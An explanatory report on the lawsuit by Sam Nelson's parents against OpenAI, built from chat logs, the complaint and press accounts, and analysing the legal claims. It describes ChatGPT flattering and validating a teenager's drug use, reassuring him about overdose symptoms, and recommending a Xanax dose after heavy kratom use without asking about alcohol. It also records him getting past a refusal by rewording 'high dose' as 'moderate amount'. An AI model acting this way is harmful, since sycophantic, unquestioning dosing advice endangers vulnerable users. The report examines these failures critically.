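# The Sam Nelson overdose lawsuit against OpenAI

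## The death, the substances and the chatbot

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose at his family's home in San Jose, California, on May 31, 2025. He had taken alcohol, the anti-anxiety drug Xanax and kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Hours earlier he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about combining Xanax and kratom. The case became public in January 2026, when the news site SFGATE published *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), which drew on 18 months of chat logs that his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, provided. The article reported that Turner-Scott, a lawyer, did not have the energy to sue at the time. On May 12, 2026, she and her husband, Angus Scott, Nelson's stepfather, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for damages in San Francisco Superior Court. *California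 Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), a Reuters story carried in Insurance Journal, reported that they also want a court order pausing ChatGPT Health, a service that lets people upload medical records and get personalized health advice.

The case was filed in California, although CBS News, in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, calls the plaintiffs "a Texas couple". Nelson was at home in San Jose for the summer when he died, and people can generally sue a company where it has its headquarters, wherever they live. OpenAI's principal place of business is San Francisco, according to *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), a long summary of the complaint by the marketing news site PPC Land. That also explains why the suit was filed in San Francisco County rather than in San Jose, which has its own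 superior court.

The press accounts also disagree on smaller details, such as Nelson's year at Merced, which does not affect the dispute. SFGATE reports that he finished his second year that spring, while PPC Land reports that he finished his first.

### The four substances

Kratom comes from the leaves of a Southeast Asian tree, *Mitragyna speciosa*. Shops in much of the United States sell it as powder, capsules and drinks. News reports on the case describe it differently. SFGATE calls it a painkiller, while ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* calls it a supplement sold as an energy booster. Both descriptions are partly right because the effect depends on the dose. Small amounts tend to act as a stimulant, but larger amounts act more like an opioid, dulling pain and causing drowsiness and, often, nausea. The main active compound, mitragynine,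 partly activates the same brain receptors as morphine.

7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH, is a close chemical relative of mitragynine that binds to opioid receptors far more strongly. Kratom leaf contains only traces of it, and the liver makes some more from mitragynine after a person swallows kratom. In the past few years manufacturers have begun selling 7-OH in concentrated tablets, gummies and shots, often as kratom, so someone who buys "kratom" may get either ground leaf or something much closer to a conventional opioid.

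People also measure leaf powder in grams and 7-OH in milligrams. SFGATE, which read the logs, reports that Nelson told ChatGPT he had taken 15 grams of kratom. PPC Land's summary of the complaint gives 15 milligrams, which would be a negligible amount of leaf but a real dose of 7-OH. The gram figure is probably right for kratom, but SFGATE also reports that Nelson opened that last conversation by asking about 7-OH and that he may have been using it.

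Xanax is a brand of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine that doctors prescribe for anxiety and panic attacks, usually starting adults at 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams a dose. It strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical, so nerve cells fire less readily and the person feels calm, then sleepy. With regular use the body adapts, so the same dose has less effect and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Since 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required benzodiazepine labels to carry its most prominent warning against taking them with opioids, because the combination can stop a person's breathing.

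Alcohol also boosts GABA, and it dampens glutamate, a chemical that excites nerve cells. It is a depressant, meaning that it slows the central nervous system. Xanax is a depressant too, as is kratom at high doses, so the combination matters more than any one substance.

The law treats the four substances very differently. Nelson was under 21, the legal age to buy alcohol. Xanax is a federally controlled drug that is illegal to possess without a prescription. Kratom and 7-OH were not federally controlled when he died. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that it would temporarily put kratom's two main compounds in Schedule I, the strictest category, but it withdrew the plan after a public outcry. The FDA has never approved kratom as a medicine and holds that companies cannot lawfully market it as a dietary supplement or food additive, but this did little to stop stores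 from selling it.

Federal policy on 7-OH began to shift two months after Nelson's death. On July 29, 2025, the FDA recommended scheduling concentrated 7-OH as a controlled substance and specified that it was not targeting natural kratom leaf. The recommendation alone does not ban the substance, because the DEA has to propose a rule and take public comment before it can make one final.

State laws on kratom and 7-OH vary. Alabama, Arkansas, Indiana, Vermont and Wisconsin had already banned kratom when Nelson died, and Louisiana's ban took effect in August 2025. That same month, Florida banned concentrated 7-OH by emergency rule but left kratom leaf on sale, and Ohio acted against 7-OH in December. California had no statewide ban on possessing kratom or 7-OH in May 2025, though its health department said later that year that sellers may not lawfully offer them as food, supplements or drugs.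 When Nelson asked a chatbot about kratom, Californians could buy it over the counter, while Xanax, which he also asked about, required a prescription.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4o and memory

The ChatGPT application generates its answers with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives. OpenAI then trains each model further so that its answers follow the company's rules, including rules on when to decline a request. Nobody writes the individual answers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told SFGATE that building such a model is more like growing an organism than coding an app. Developers can steer the model's behavior, but they cannot yet identify the cause when it goes wrong.

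OpenAI periodically replaces the model behind ChatGPT without changing the product's name. GPT-4o, the model at the center of the lawsuit, was released on May 13, 2024. Nelson had been using ChatGPT since 2023, when he was still in high school, so he used at least two models. An earlier model refused to answer the first drug question that SFGATE describes, about kratom in November 2023. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o repeatedly after its release, so the version that answered Nelson in May 2025 differed from the one released a year earlier. Evidence of how the model behaved on one date is therefore only a rough guide to how it behaved on another.

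OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying subscribers complained that they missed its conversational style and warmth. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT for good on February 13, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Maggie Harrison Dupré of the technology site Futurism, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, writes that the retirement came amid a run of consumer safety lawsuits. The timing is consistent with the lawsuits having influenced the decision, but OpenAI's announcement does not mention them, and such low usage would be reason enough to drop an old product.

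Apart from the short gap in August, the public could still use GPT-4o in ChatGPT for more than eight months after Nelson's death. After retiring the model from ChatGPT, OpenAI kept it available in its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's spokesman has said that Nelson's conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, but that statement is about the consumer app, not the API.

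ChatGPT's memory feature stores information about users outside the language model. The model itself does not learn from a conversation while it is happening. It works from the text it is given, normally the current chat, up to a maximum length called the context window, and that text does not carry over to a new chat. With memory on, the system saves short notes about the user, such as their job, diet or preferred tone, and adds them to the text the model receives in later conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature so that ChatGPT could also draw on a user's past chats beyond the saved notes. Users can read and delete the notes or switch the feature off. The complaint alleges that it was on by default.

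As a result, two people can type the same question and get different answers, because the model is given different notes. According to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Nelson's stored details came to include a serious substance use disorder. SFGATE reports that his stored history was "100% full" by the time he died, and concludes that his earlier conversations heavily shaped the replies he got. That may well be so, but a full history is weak evidence of how much any particular answer depended on it. Testing that would require running the same question with and without the notes.

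### How a California civil case proceeds

A civil lawsuit in California starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs give their account of what happened, the laws they say the defendant broke and what they want the court to do. Lawyers write a complaint to persuade, and no judge checks its facts before they file it. The Nelson complaint is 57 pages long and reproduces screenshots of the chats. The screenshots are better evidence than the text around them, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which ones to include. Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and a clinic at Yale Law School signed the complaint. Their press release, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, presents as fact the allegation that Nelson died after he "followed medical advice from ChatGPT".

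The defendant can reply with an answer, which admits or denies the allegations, or with a demurrer, which argues that the law gives the plaintiffs no remedy even if everything they allege is true. OpenAI might argue, for instance, that a chatbot's reply is not a "product". Because the judge assumes the alleged facts are true when ruling on a demurrer, a decision to let the Nelson case proceed would not be a finding that ChatGPT gave bad advice or that the advice killed anyone. A judge who accepts the demurrer often lets the plaintiffs rewrite the complaint.

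The next stage is discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. Most of the facts in a case like this would come out at this stage. The family could ask for OpenAI's internal safety tests and the instructions it gave the model. OpenAI could ask for Nelson's medical records and for every chat, including those not in the complaint. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Otherwise the case goes to trial, unless the parties settle, as most do. The family would have to prove its claims are more likely true than not, and nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, require stronger proof. A judge would decide the request to pause ChatGPT Health, because it is a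 request for an injunction.

Plaintiffs in four counties had filed twelve suits against OpenAI before the Nelson suit. On February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate those twelve. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, so that the parties argue the shared legal questions and collect the shared evidence once. OpenAI supported coordination. Two of the plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, whose teenage son died by suicide. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge was in place. During the pause, no party could pursue a demurrer or bring a motion to force the other side to produce evidence.

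That order came three months before the Nelson complaint, so it does not cover the case, but parties to later suits can ask to have them added to the group, and many have. Mike Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could double from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination could save the Nelson family much work, since the petition for the earlier cases warned of terabytes of electronic records, many of which would concern the same model. It could also slow the family down, because most of the first suits concern suicide or a mental health crisis,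 and an accidental overdose raises medical questions that those cases do not share.

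## What the chat logs show

Most of what the public knows about Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT comes from SFGATE's article, which quotes logs that Turner-Scott provided, and the complaint, which reproduces screenshots from April 2023 to the morning of his death. PPC Land (2026) describes about ten of those exchanges by date. The article and the complaint clearly overlap on only two conversations, one about cough syrup and the one on the night he died. Nearly everything else comes from a single source and can't be cross-checked.

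Both accounts also cover only a tiny part of Nelson's chats. According to PPC Land, graphs in the complaint show his messages rising from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month shortly before he died. Published accounts quote a few dozen messages in total. The monthly counts include everything he used ChatGPT for, which according to SFGATE included computer problems, psychology homework, tattoos, religion and an argument with a friend. Neither account gives the share of messages that concerned drugs, or how often ChatGPT declined to answer them. The excerpts are therefore good evidence that ChatGPT gave him particular answers, but weak evidence of how typical those answers were.

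### November 2023 to December 2024

In the earliest screenshot, from April 25, 2023, Nelson asked about current events, not drugs, and got a general, impersonal answer.

The first drug question that SFGATE describes was on November 19, 2023, when Nelson, then 18, asked how much kratom would produce a strong high. He said he could find little information online and did not want to take too much by accident. ChatGPT declined after four seconds and pointed him to a health care professional. Eleven seconds later, Nelson wrote "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the tab.

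The complaint dates Nelson's first drug questions to January 2024, two months after that exchange. The dates probably do not conflict, because the November question was only about kratom, while PPC Land describes the January questions as being about how to safely combine substances, including prescription pills, alcohol and nicotine. Nelson often began these questions with "will I be ok if" or "is it safe to consume". A screenshot from April 9, 2024 shows ChatGPT still refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs.

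He was a legal adult when he first asked, but SFGATE is inconsistent about whether he was in high school or college. It reports that he started at Merced in the fall of 2023, but also describes him that November as "on the verge of college". The second description fits the complaint, which puts him a year lower at Merced than SFGATE does.

PPC Land reports that on June 3, 2024, three weeks after the release of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's memory recorded that Nelson had a polysubstance abuse disorder, meaning that he was misusing several drugs. On June 27 it recorded his stated interest in drug use. The second entry resembles the preferences that the memory feature is meant to cater to, although the first was a reason for caution. PPC Land does not report whether Nelson had said he had a disorder or the model had inferred it from his questions. In either case, the system had stored information about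 his drug problem almost a year before he died.

ChatGPT's tone had also changed by that fall. A screenshot from September 3, 2024, shows it telling Nelson "You're never alone", and the complaint quotes another message saying it would be there whenever he needed to talk.

After the April refusal, the next drug exchange that SFGATE or PPC Land dates is from December 1, 2024, when ChatGPT set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, under bold subheadings. The complaint attributes the change in ChatGPT's responses to the launch of GPT-4o. The launch fell within that gap of nearly eight months, but the dates alone don't show whether GPT-4o or some other change to ChatGPT was responsible. A drug answer from the summer of 2024, if the full logs contain one, would considerably narrow down when the change happened.

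On December 9, Nelson asked how much Xanax and alcohol together could kill a man of a certain weight who had some tolerance to both. He added, "please give actual numerical answers and dont dodge the question." SFGATE cites this as an example of Nelson ordering the chatbot around, but does not report ChatGPT's reply. His reason for asking is unclear from the wording. He may have wanted to stay below a lethal amount, which would fit his first kratom question, or he may have had a much worse reason. Xanax and alcohol were two of the three substances that killed him almost six months later.

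### February to May 2025

On February 3, 2025, Nelson asked whether he could safely combine a "high dose" of Xanax with cannabis, and mentioned that cannabis normally made him anxious. ChatGPT told him it was not safe. After a short exchange, Nelson changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". ChatGPT then recommended a type of cannabis and a maximum dose of Xanax, prefacing the advice with "If you still want to try it".

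Nelson had changed only an adjective. A smaller dose is less dangerous, so a somewhat different answer would have been reasonable, but "moderate" conveys very little when it comes from someone with a high tolerance, and SFGATE does not report ChatGPT asking how much he had in mind. SFGATE describes him as manipulating OpenAI's rules, though it took no technical skill to change a word or, as he did elsewhere in the logs, to present his drug questions as theoretical curiosity.

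SFGATE does not date some of the more personal exchanges. In one, Nelson asked whether the antidepressant Zoloft could help him talk to his parents. In another, he thanked ChatGPT for an answer about mixing Xanax and alcohol with "love you pookie". ChatGPT returned the endearment, told him to stay safe and added a blue heart. Turner-Scott told SFGATE that her son had very good friends but felt that ChatGPT was his best friend.

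By May 2025, ChatGPT's advice had become more detailed and personal. On May 2, it gave Nelson two programs for lowering his tolerance to kratom, one gradual and one abrupt, and reasonably labeled the gradual one the safest. In the programs, it also recommended other substances to ease the withdrawal. According to PPC Land, one was a depressant that the FDA has not approved and that can itself quickly cause addiction. On May 13, ChatGPT described how a Xanax high would develop over time, adjusting for Nelson's weight and tolerance.

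The May 17 conversation is the longest and strangest in SFGATE's account. It began with a request for help with a possible "Xanax overdose emergency". According to the log, a friend was typing because Nelson's headache was too severe for him to type. The friend wrote that Nelson had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets the night before. SFGATE calls the number almost unbelievable, and the friend's messages are the only source for it. ChatGPT replied that Nelson was in "a life-threatening medical emergency" and urged him to get help, which SFGATE considers textbook advice.

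The conversation continued for about ten hours. ChatGPT kept warning Nelson that he was taking dangerous amounts, but it also told him how to reduce his tolerance to Xanax so that a single tablet would have a strong effect. In the same conversation, it told him that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom. He asked about exactly that two weeks later, on the night he died.

Hours into the chat, after apparently taking the two drugs together, Nelson asked whether the combination could blur his vision. He asked ChatGPT to leave out the medical dangers, because he did not want to worry. ChatGPT acknowledged that his central nervous system might be slowing down, then told him that what he felt was "normal under the influence of that combo" and would probably wear off, as long as he had no flashing lights, full double vision or missing parts of his visual field.

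The blurred vision did wear off, but Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that it could have been a sign of Nelson's nervous system beginning to shut down. Smolin said he would have told Nelson that the worry was justified and that he could not discuss the symptom without discussing the dangers. ChatGPT reassured Nelson, even though the conversation had opened with a report of a massive Xanax overdose. The symptoms it told him to watch for all concerned his eyesight, but the main danger of taking Xanax with kratom is that breathing slows or stops.

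SFGATE doesn't date the cough-syrup conversation but describes it before the May 17 overdose scare, so readers could think it came first. PPC Land reports that on May 26 ChatGPT advised Nelson on how to get the most from a trip on DXM, a cough suppressant that causes hallucinations in large amounts. Both accounts give the same recommended amount, so they very likely describe the same conversation. If so, it took place nine days after the overdose scare and five days before Nelson's death.

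ChatGPT wrote Nelson a plan based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and said the plan would minimize "nausea, anxiety, and bad vibes". Later it suggested a playlist and offered to fine-tune the trip for "maximum out-of-body dissociation". When Nelson said he had become "stuck in a loop of asking you things", ChatGPT told him to "keep texting away". Nearly ten hours later, he said he might take a larger dose next time. ChatGPT praised his "good harm reduction instincts" and told him, "You're doing this right."

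Harm reduction is the public-health practice of making drug use less dangerous for people who will not stop. It includes advising someone to space out doses or avoid a particular mixture, but not congratulating him on a plan to take more. SFGATE is not quite consistent about who proposed the larger dose. In its opening paragraphs, ChatGPT recommends one after writing "Hell yes", while in the fuller account Nelson raises the idea and ChatGPT approves it. The two passages may describe different moments.

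### The night of May 31

Nelson had told his mother that month about his struggles with alcohol. On May 30 they went to a Kaiser Permanente clinic, where he had a health screening and got a phone number to book an appointment with a psychiatrist. They got dinner at his favorite restaurant that evening, and he stayed up late playing video games.

SFGATE reports that Nelson's last conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about "7-OH Consumption and Dosing". That phrase looks more like an automatic ChatGPT chat title than something a teenager would type, so his actual question may have been different. At some point before ChatGPT recommended Xanax, it also discussed taking sedatives to reach a nodding state, in which a person drifts in and out of consciousness. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes ChatGPT as telling Nelson that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines for this purpose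 is "how people stop breathing".

Shortly before 12:21 a.m., Nelson wrote that he had taken 15 grams of kratom. The screenshots show ChatGPT acknowledging that the amount was excessive and that he had built up a high tolerance. At 12:21 he asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?"

ChatGPT warned him about the combination and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken "other depressants like alcohol". It then said Xanax could calm his body and "smooth out the tail end of the high". Under the words "Your Best Move Right Now", it recommended sipping cold lemon water, lying down propped up, and taking 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of Xanax if his symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. It ended by offering to "troubleshoot further" if he was still nauseous after an hour, and listed a "Benadryl combo" among the things they could discuss. Benadryl is an over-the-counter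 allergy medicine that causes drowsiness.

The condition about alcohol was sound, but Nelson did not meet it because he had been drinking. SFGATE does not report him mentioning alcohol that night or ChatGPT asking about it, although he had asked about combining alcohol and Xanax at least twice before. Smolin told SFGATE that failing to ask necessary follow-up questions is a general problem with medical advice from AI. The condition also did not account for the kratom. Nelson had just reported a dose large enough for kratom itself to act as a depressant, and Smolin would never recommend any amount of Xanax to someone who had taken that much.

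The other condition was much too easy to satisfy. ChatGPT treated anxiety as enough reason to take the Xanax, even without severe nausea, and the logs show that Nelson had been struggling with anxiety for much of the time he used ChatGPT.

Tech Justice Law, Gizmodo and Futurism's *Not a Doctor* all report that ChatGPT never advised Nelson to seek medical attention on the night of May 31. On May 17, it had urged him to get help in its first reply. The responses may have differed because the friend called the situation an overdose from the start on May 17, whereas on May 31 Nelson presented his nausea as a side effect he wanted to get rid of.

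Neither SFGATE nor PPC Land quotes a message in which Nelson reports taking the Xanax, so the published excerpts do not show when he took it, how much he took, or whether he had already taken some when he asked. Turner-Scott went to his room at around 1:45 p.m. and found him not breathing. SFGATE's times put the chat and her discovery on the same day, May 31, more than 13 hours apart, though Gizmodo places the discovery on the next day and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* places it on the next morning. She found the conversation a few weeks later, after the toxicology report had arrived, when she opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details.

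### Conflicting accounts of the last conversation

The complaint, the lawyers who filed it and the reporters who summarized it describe parts of that night differently from SFGATE.

| Point | SFGATE, from the logs | The complaint or the plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Kratom taken | 15 grams | 15 milligrams (PPC Land) |
| Symptoms reported | Nausea | Also blurred vision and hiccups (PPC Land) |
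| Benadryl | A topic to discuss if the nausea lasted | Something ChatGPT advised him to take (Tech Justice Law) |
| Xanax | Nelson asked about it | ChatGPT's dosage was "unprompted" (Tech Justice Law) |
| Warning | The mix was dangerous, and he should not add Xanax to alcohol | Not "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal" (Tech Justice Law) |

The May 2 conversation supports the gram figure for kratom. PPC Land reports that the tolerance program adjusted Nelson's kratom by the gram, so he was evidently using leaf rather than 7-OH four weeks before his death. He may have switched after that.

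It is harder to tell which symptoms Nelson reported on May 31. SFGATE mentions blurred vision on May 17 but not on May 31. Nelson may have had it on both nights, or the summary may have combined the two conversations. The symptoms matter more than the kratom figure because nausea is a common effect of too much kratom, while blurred vision and hiccups would have been a stronger sign that something was going wrong. The complaint treats the hiccups as a possible sign of shallow breathing. If Nelson reported these symptoms that night, ChatGPT had more reason to tell him to get help than SFGATE's account suggests.

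In the wording SFGATE gives, ChatGPT offers to discuss a combination with Benadryl later but does not recommend taking it. The complaint may be relying on a different message. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that ChatGPT suggested Nelson could add Benadryl to get the effect he wanted. That sounds like a reply about getting high rather than about nausea, and could come from the earlier part of the conversation, which was about sedation. Several accounts of the complaint also say ChatGPT suggested that he go to a "dark, quiet room", which SFGATE does not mention.

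The lawyers' word "unprompted" is misleading, because Nelson raised Xanax that night. Two reports that draw on the complaint agree with SFGATE on this. Futurism writes that he asked whether taking Xanax could help, and Boing Boing's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT advised drug combos that killed a college student* (2026) says he asked whether he could combine it with kratom. The lawyers could argue more narrowly that ChatGPT supplied the number of milligrams, since Nelson asked only whether a small amount would work. They could also point out that ChatGPT had already told him on May 17 that Xanax relieved this kind of nausea, though SFGATE does not report which of them brought up the drug on that occasion.

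The claim about warnings comes from Matthew Bergman, founding attorney of the Social Media Victims Law Center, and whether it holds up depends on how literally one reads it. ABA Journal shortened the allegation to a drug combination prescribed "without warning of risk", which is wrong. Boing Boing quotes ChatGPT as saying the combination "could be risky", and the complaint itself quotes the line about how people stop breathing. Bergman referred more carefully to a warning that the mix could be fatal. According to Futurism, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT never gave Nelson that warning about kratom and Xanax, and none of the replies SFGATE quotes from that night contradicts this. The remark about breathing comes closest, but it concerned sedatives and benzodiazepines, and Nelson would have had to work out for himself that it also applied to kratom.

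In September 2026 the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi went further than these earlier accounts, reporting that Turner-Scott had testified to Congress that ChatGPT assured her son the combination was safe. The published excerpts from May 31 contain no such assurance. The closest is the May 17 reply, in which ChatGPT told Nelson that his blurred vision was normal for someone who had taken both drugs.

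## The family's case

The family argues that Nelson was trying not to overdose, that he trusted ChatGPT to help him, and that it gave him advice no competent doctor with the same information would have given. Gizmodo quotes the complaint's summary of this argument: "Sam died by taking the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide." The family does not have to show that ChatGPT called kratom and Xanax a safe combination.

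The logs support the claim that Nelson was trying to stay safe. In his earliest known question about drugs, he said he did not want to take too much kratom by accident, and on the night he died he asked about Xanax "in small amounts". The complaint also alleges, according to PPC Land, that he once told his mother ChatGPT "had to be right" because it had access to "everything on the internet". His parents knew he used ChatGPT and thought of it as an advanced search engine. Turner-Scott said in a Scripps News interview published by ABC15 that they "had no idea it was capable of even talking to him about drug use".

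Nelson also wanted to get high, and some of his questions, such as those about cough syrup, were about how to make a trip stronger rather than safer. The family includes those exchanges in its complaint and blames ChatGPT for encouraging him. According to ABA Journal, the complaint calls the chatbot a "validator of harmful behaviors" that "gamified the pursuit of getting high". These exchanges are consistent with the rest of the family's account, because a person can want to get high and also want to survive.

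The family's case is most persuasive when it compares ChatGPT with a doctor. ChatGPT's memory held a note that Nelson had a serious drug problem. The complaint alleges that the system used its stored information to personalize its drug advice, when it should have stopped or referred him to professional help. On his last night, ChatGPT described how mixing sedatives stops people breathing, and in the same conversation recommended a dose of Xanax when he had just reported taking a large amount of kratom. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that any licensed medical professional "would have recognized" the combination "as deadly". Turner-Scott told Deseret News (2026) that "any doctor would lose their license" for the kind of advice ChatGPT gave her son.

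The family also argues that ChatGPT's earlier behavior was safer. In April 2024, ChatGPT was still refusing Nelson's questions about recreational drugs, and the family argues that he would have been better protected if OpenAI had not changed that.

### The plaintiffs, their lawyers and the defendants

Three legal groups represent Turner-Scott and Scott. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organization led by executive director Meetali Jain, helped bring the first lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.AI. The Social Media Victims Law Center, Matthew Bergman's firm, was founded in 2021 and sues technology companies under product liability law. The third is the Tech Accountability & Competition Project at Yale Law School, where David Dinielli supervises students working on such cases.

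Bergman told Daily Journal that this was the first of several cases his side had encountered in which the harm came from false medical or scientific information. His side's earlier cases concerned chatbots that coached users on suicide or reinforced delusions. The lawyers are therefore applying claims from those cases to a somewhat different kind of injury.

Two of the three groups that sued for the Nelson family filed another complaint seven weeks later, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), for a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. It makes seven of the Nelson complaint's nine claims, leaving out the two that require a death. The lawyers seem to have reused some of the text, because the claim against Altman mentions "Sam's death", although their client, Michael, is alive. The Lines complaint is therefore a good guide to the legal theories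 in the Nelson case, though it gives only the plaintiffs' reading of the law.

It also explains why the lawyers sue each part of OpenAI. The table combines its reasons with PPC Land's list of the Nelson defendants.

| Defendant | Why the family is suing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc. | The parent body, which governs the other companies and set OpenAI's safety mission |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Built, marketed and sold GPT-4o |
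| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the intellectual property in GPT-4o and profits from it |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Successor to the earlier companies after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring |
| Sam Altman | Allegedly overruled safety staff to release GPT-4o early |

PPC Land lists OpenAI OpCo as a defendant in the suit, but Tech Justice Law's website omits it from the case listing. The Lines complaint gives OpenAI Group PBC as OpCo's new name, which may be why the listing includes only one of them. However, *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal lawsuit in Florida, names the two as separate companies. PPC Land's list is probably correct for the Nelson complaint, since PPC Land also reports a separate reason for suing Group PBC.

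OpenAI formed Group PBC on October 28, 2025, almost five months after Nelson died. If Group PBC is OpCo under a new name, it can be held liable for OpCo's past conduct. If it is a new company, the family has to show that it took on its predecessors' liabilities. The distinction is unlikely to decide the case, because the family is also suing the older companies.

### Defective design

The family's first claim is strict liability for a design defect. In its complaint, the family blames five features of GPT-4o, including its memory and its tendency to agree with the user. The family must prove that OpenAI supplied a defectively designed product, that Nelson used it in a way the company could reasonably foresee, and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death. Because liability is strict, it does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI can dispute every element of the claim,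 including whether a chatbot is a product.

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff needs to meet only one. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction vehicle.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The family could apply this test to the May 31 exchange about nausea, in which ChatGPT suggested a specific dose of Xanax as part of Nelson's best move. They could argue that an ordinary person would expect that advice to be safe for someone who had taken the amount of kratom Nelson had just reported.

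OpenAI could answer that ordinary people know chatbots make mistakes, and that this reply included a warning about the mix and an instruction not to take Xanax on top of alcohol. A jury could reasonably side with either party. The judge might also keep the jury from using this test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, but few could say how safely a language model ought to handle questions about drug interactions.

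The risk-benefit test suits complicated products better. Once the family shows that the design helped cause the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what costs and drawbacks that design would have had.

On February 3, ChatGPT gave Nelson a maximum dose of Xanax after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". OpenAI could point out that a model that adapts to a changed question is more useful than one that rejects every message mentioning Xanax. But ChatGPT could have asked how many milligrams he meant and whether he had taken anything else, which would have taken almost no effort and kept most of the benefit.

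Going back to outright refusal is harder to defend under this test. It was clearly feasible, since ChatGPT had done it before, but when ChatGPT refused Nelson's kratom question in 2023, he left without any safety information.

Nothing suggests that the February exchange injured Nelson. It helps the family's case only as evidence of a design weakness that also affected the May 31 reply, in which ChatGPT again recommended a dose without asking what else he had taken.

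### Failure to warn

A product can be defective because it lacks a warning, even if its design is reasonable. To prove strict liability, the family has to show that OpenAI knew of the danger or could have known from the science of the time. It also has to show that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, that OpenAI did not warn them adequately, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the death.

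One of the two kinds of warning at issue concerns the drugs. ChatGPT allegedly told Nelson that mixing kratom and Xanax was risky, but not that it could be deadly. According to CBS News, the suit also claims that ChatGPT advised him the mix was safe, but the family has a stronger argument that the warning was too weak.

The other, a warning about ChatGPT, fits this kind of claim better because the law requires manufacturers to disclose the dangers of their own products. OpenAI might, for example, have told users that the chatbot could give unsafe drug advice or that its safeguards could fail. Nelson's remark that ChatGPT "had to be right" and his mother's surprise that it would discuss drugs suggest that neither of them recognized the danger. The Lines complaint argues that proper warnings would have made the client more skeptical and prompted his family and friends to monitor his use.

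It is uncertain whether a warning would have changed what Nelson did. Two weeks before his death, he asked ChatGPT to leave out the medical dangers because he did not want to worry, which suggests he might have ignored a general warning. He was also an adult living away from home for much of the year, so his parents had limited control over how he used ChatGPT. A specific warning on the last night that kratom and Xanax together could stop his breathing would have been harder to dismiss.

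### Negligence and unlicensed medical practice

The family also brings the design and warning claims as negligence claims. The facts are largely the same, but the jury would judge OpenAI's conduct rather than the product. The family has to prove that OpenAI owed users like Nelson a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this lack of care was a substantial factor in his death.

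The family's main evidence for negligent design is the allegedly rushed safety testing before GPT-4o's release. The complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, also alleges that giving Nelson such detailed and personal medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". If the family can prove this, it would help their case, because a jury may well think a company careless for missing its own standard. It would not settle the claim, since a company can set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

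To prove negligent failure to warn, the family has to show that OpenAI knew or should have known that using ChatGPT this way could be dangerous, and that a reasonable company would have warned users. Tech Justice Law claims that OpenAI released the product knowing that people used it as "a de facto medical triage system". The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT about health every day. OpenAI gave that number in connection with ChatGPT Health, which launched after Nelson's death, so it does not show what the company knew in May 2025. Internal usage data from before then would be much better evidence.

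Bringing both versions could give the family a fallback if a court rules that ChatGPT's answers are not a product. That ruling would end the two strict liability claims, which require a product. The negligence claims might survive because ordinary negligence can also apply to services and other conduct.

A separate negligence claim accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. California's Evidence Code lets a court presume that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

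- The defendant broke a law.
- Breaking it caused the death or injury.
- The law aims to prevent that type of harm.
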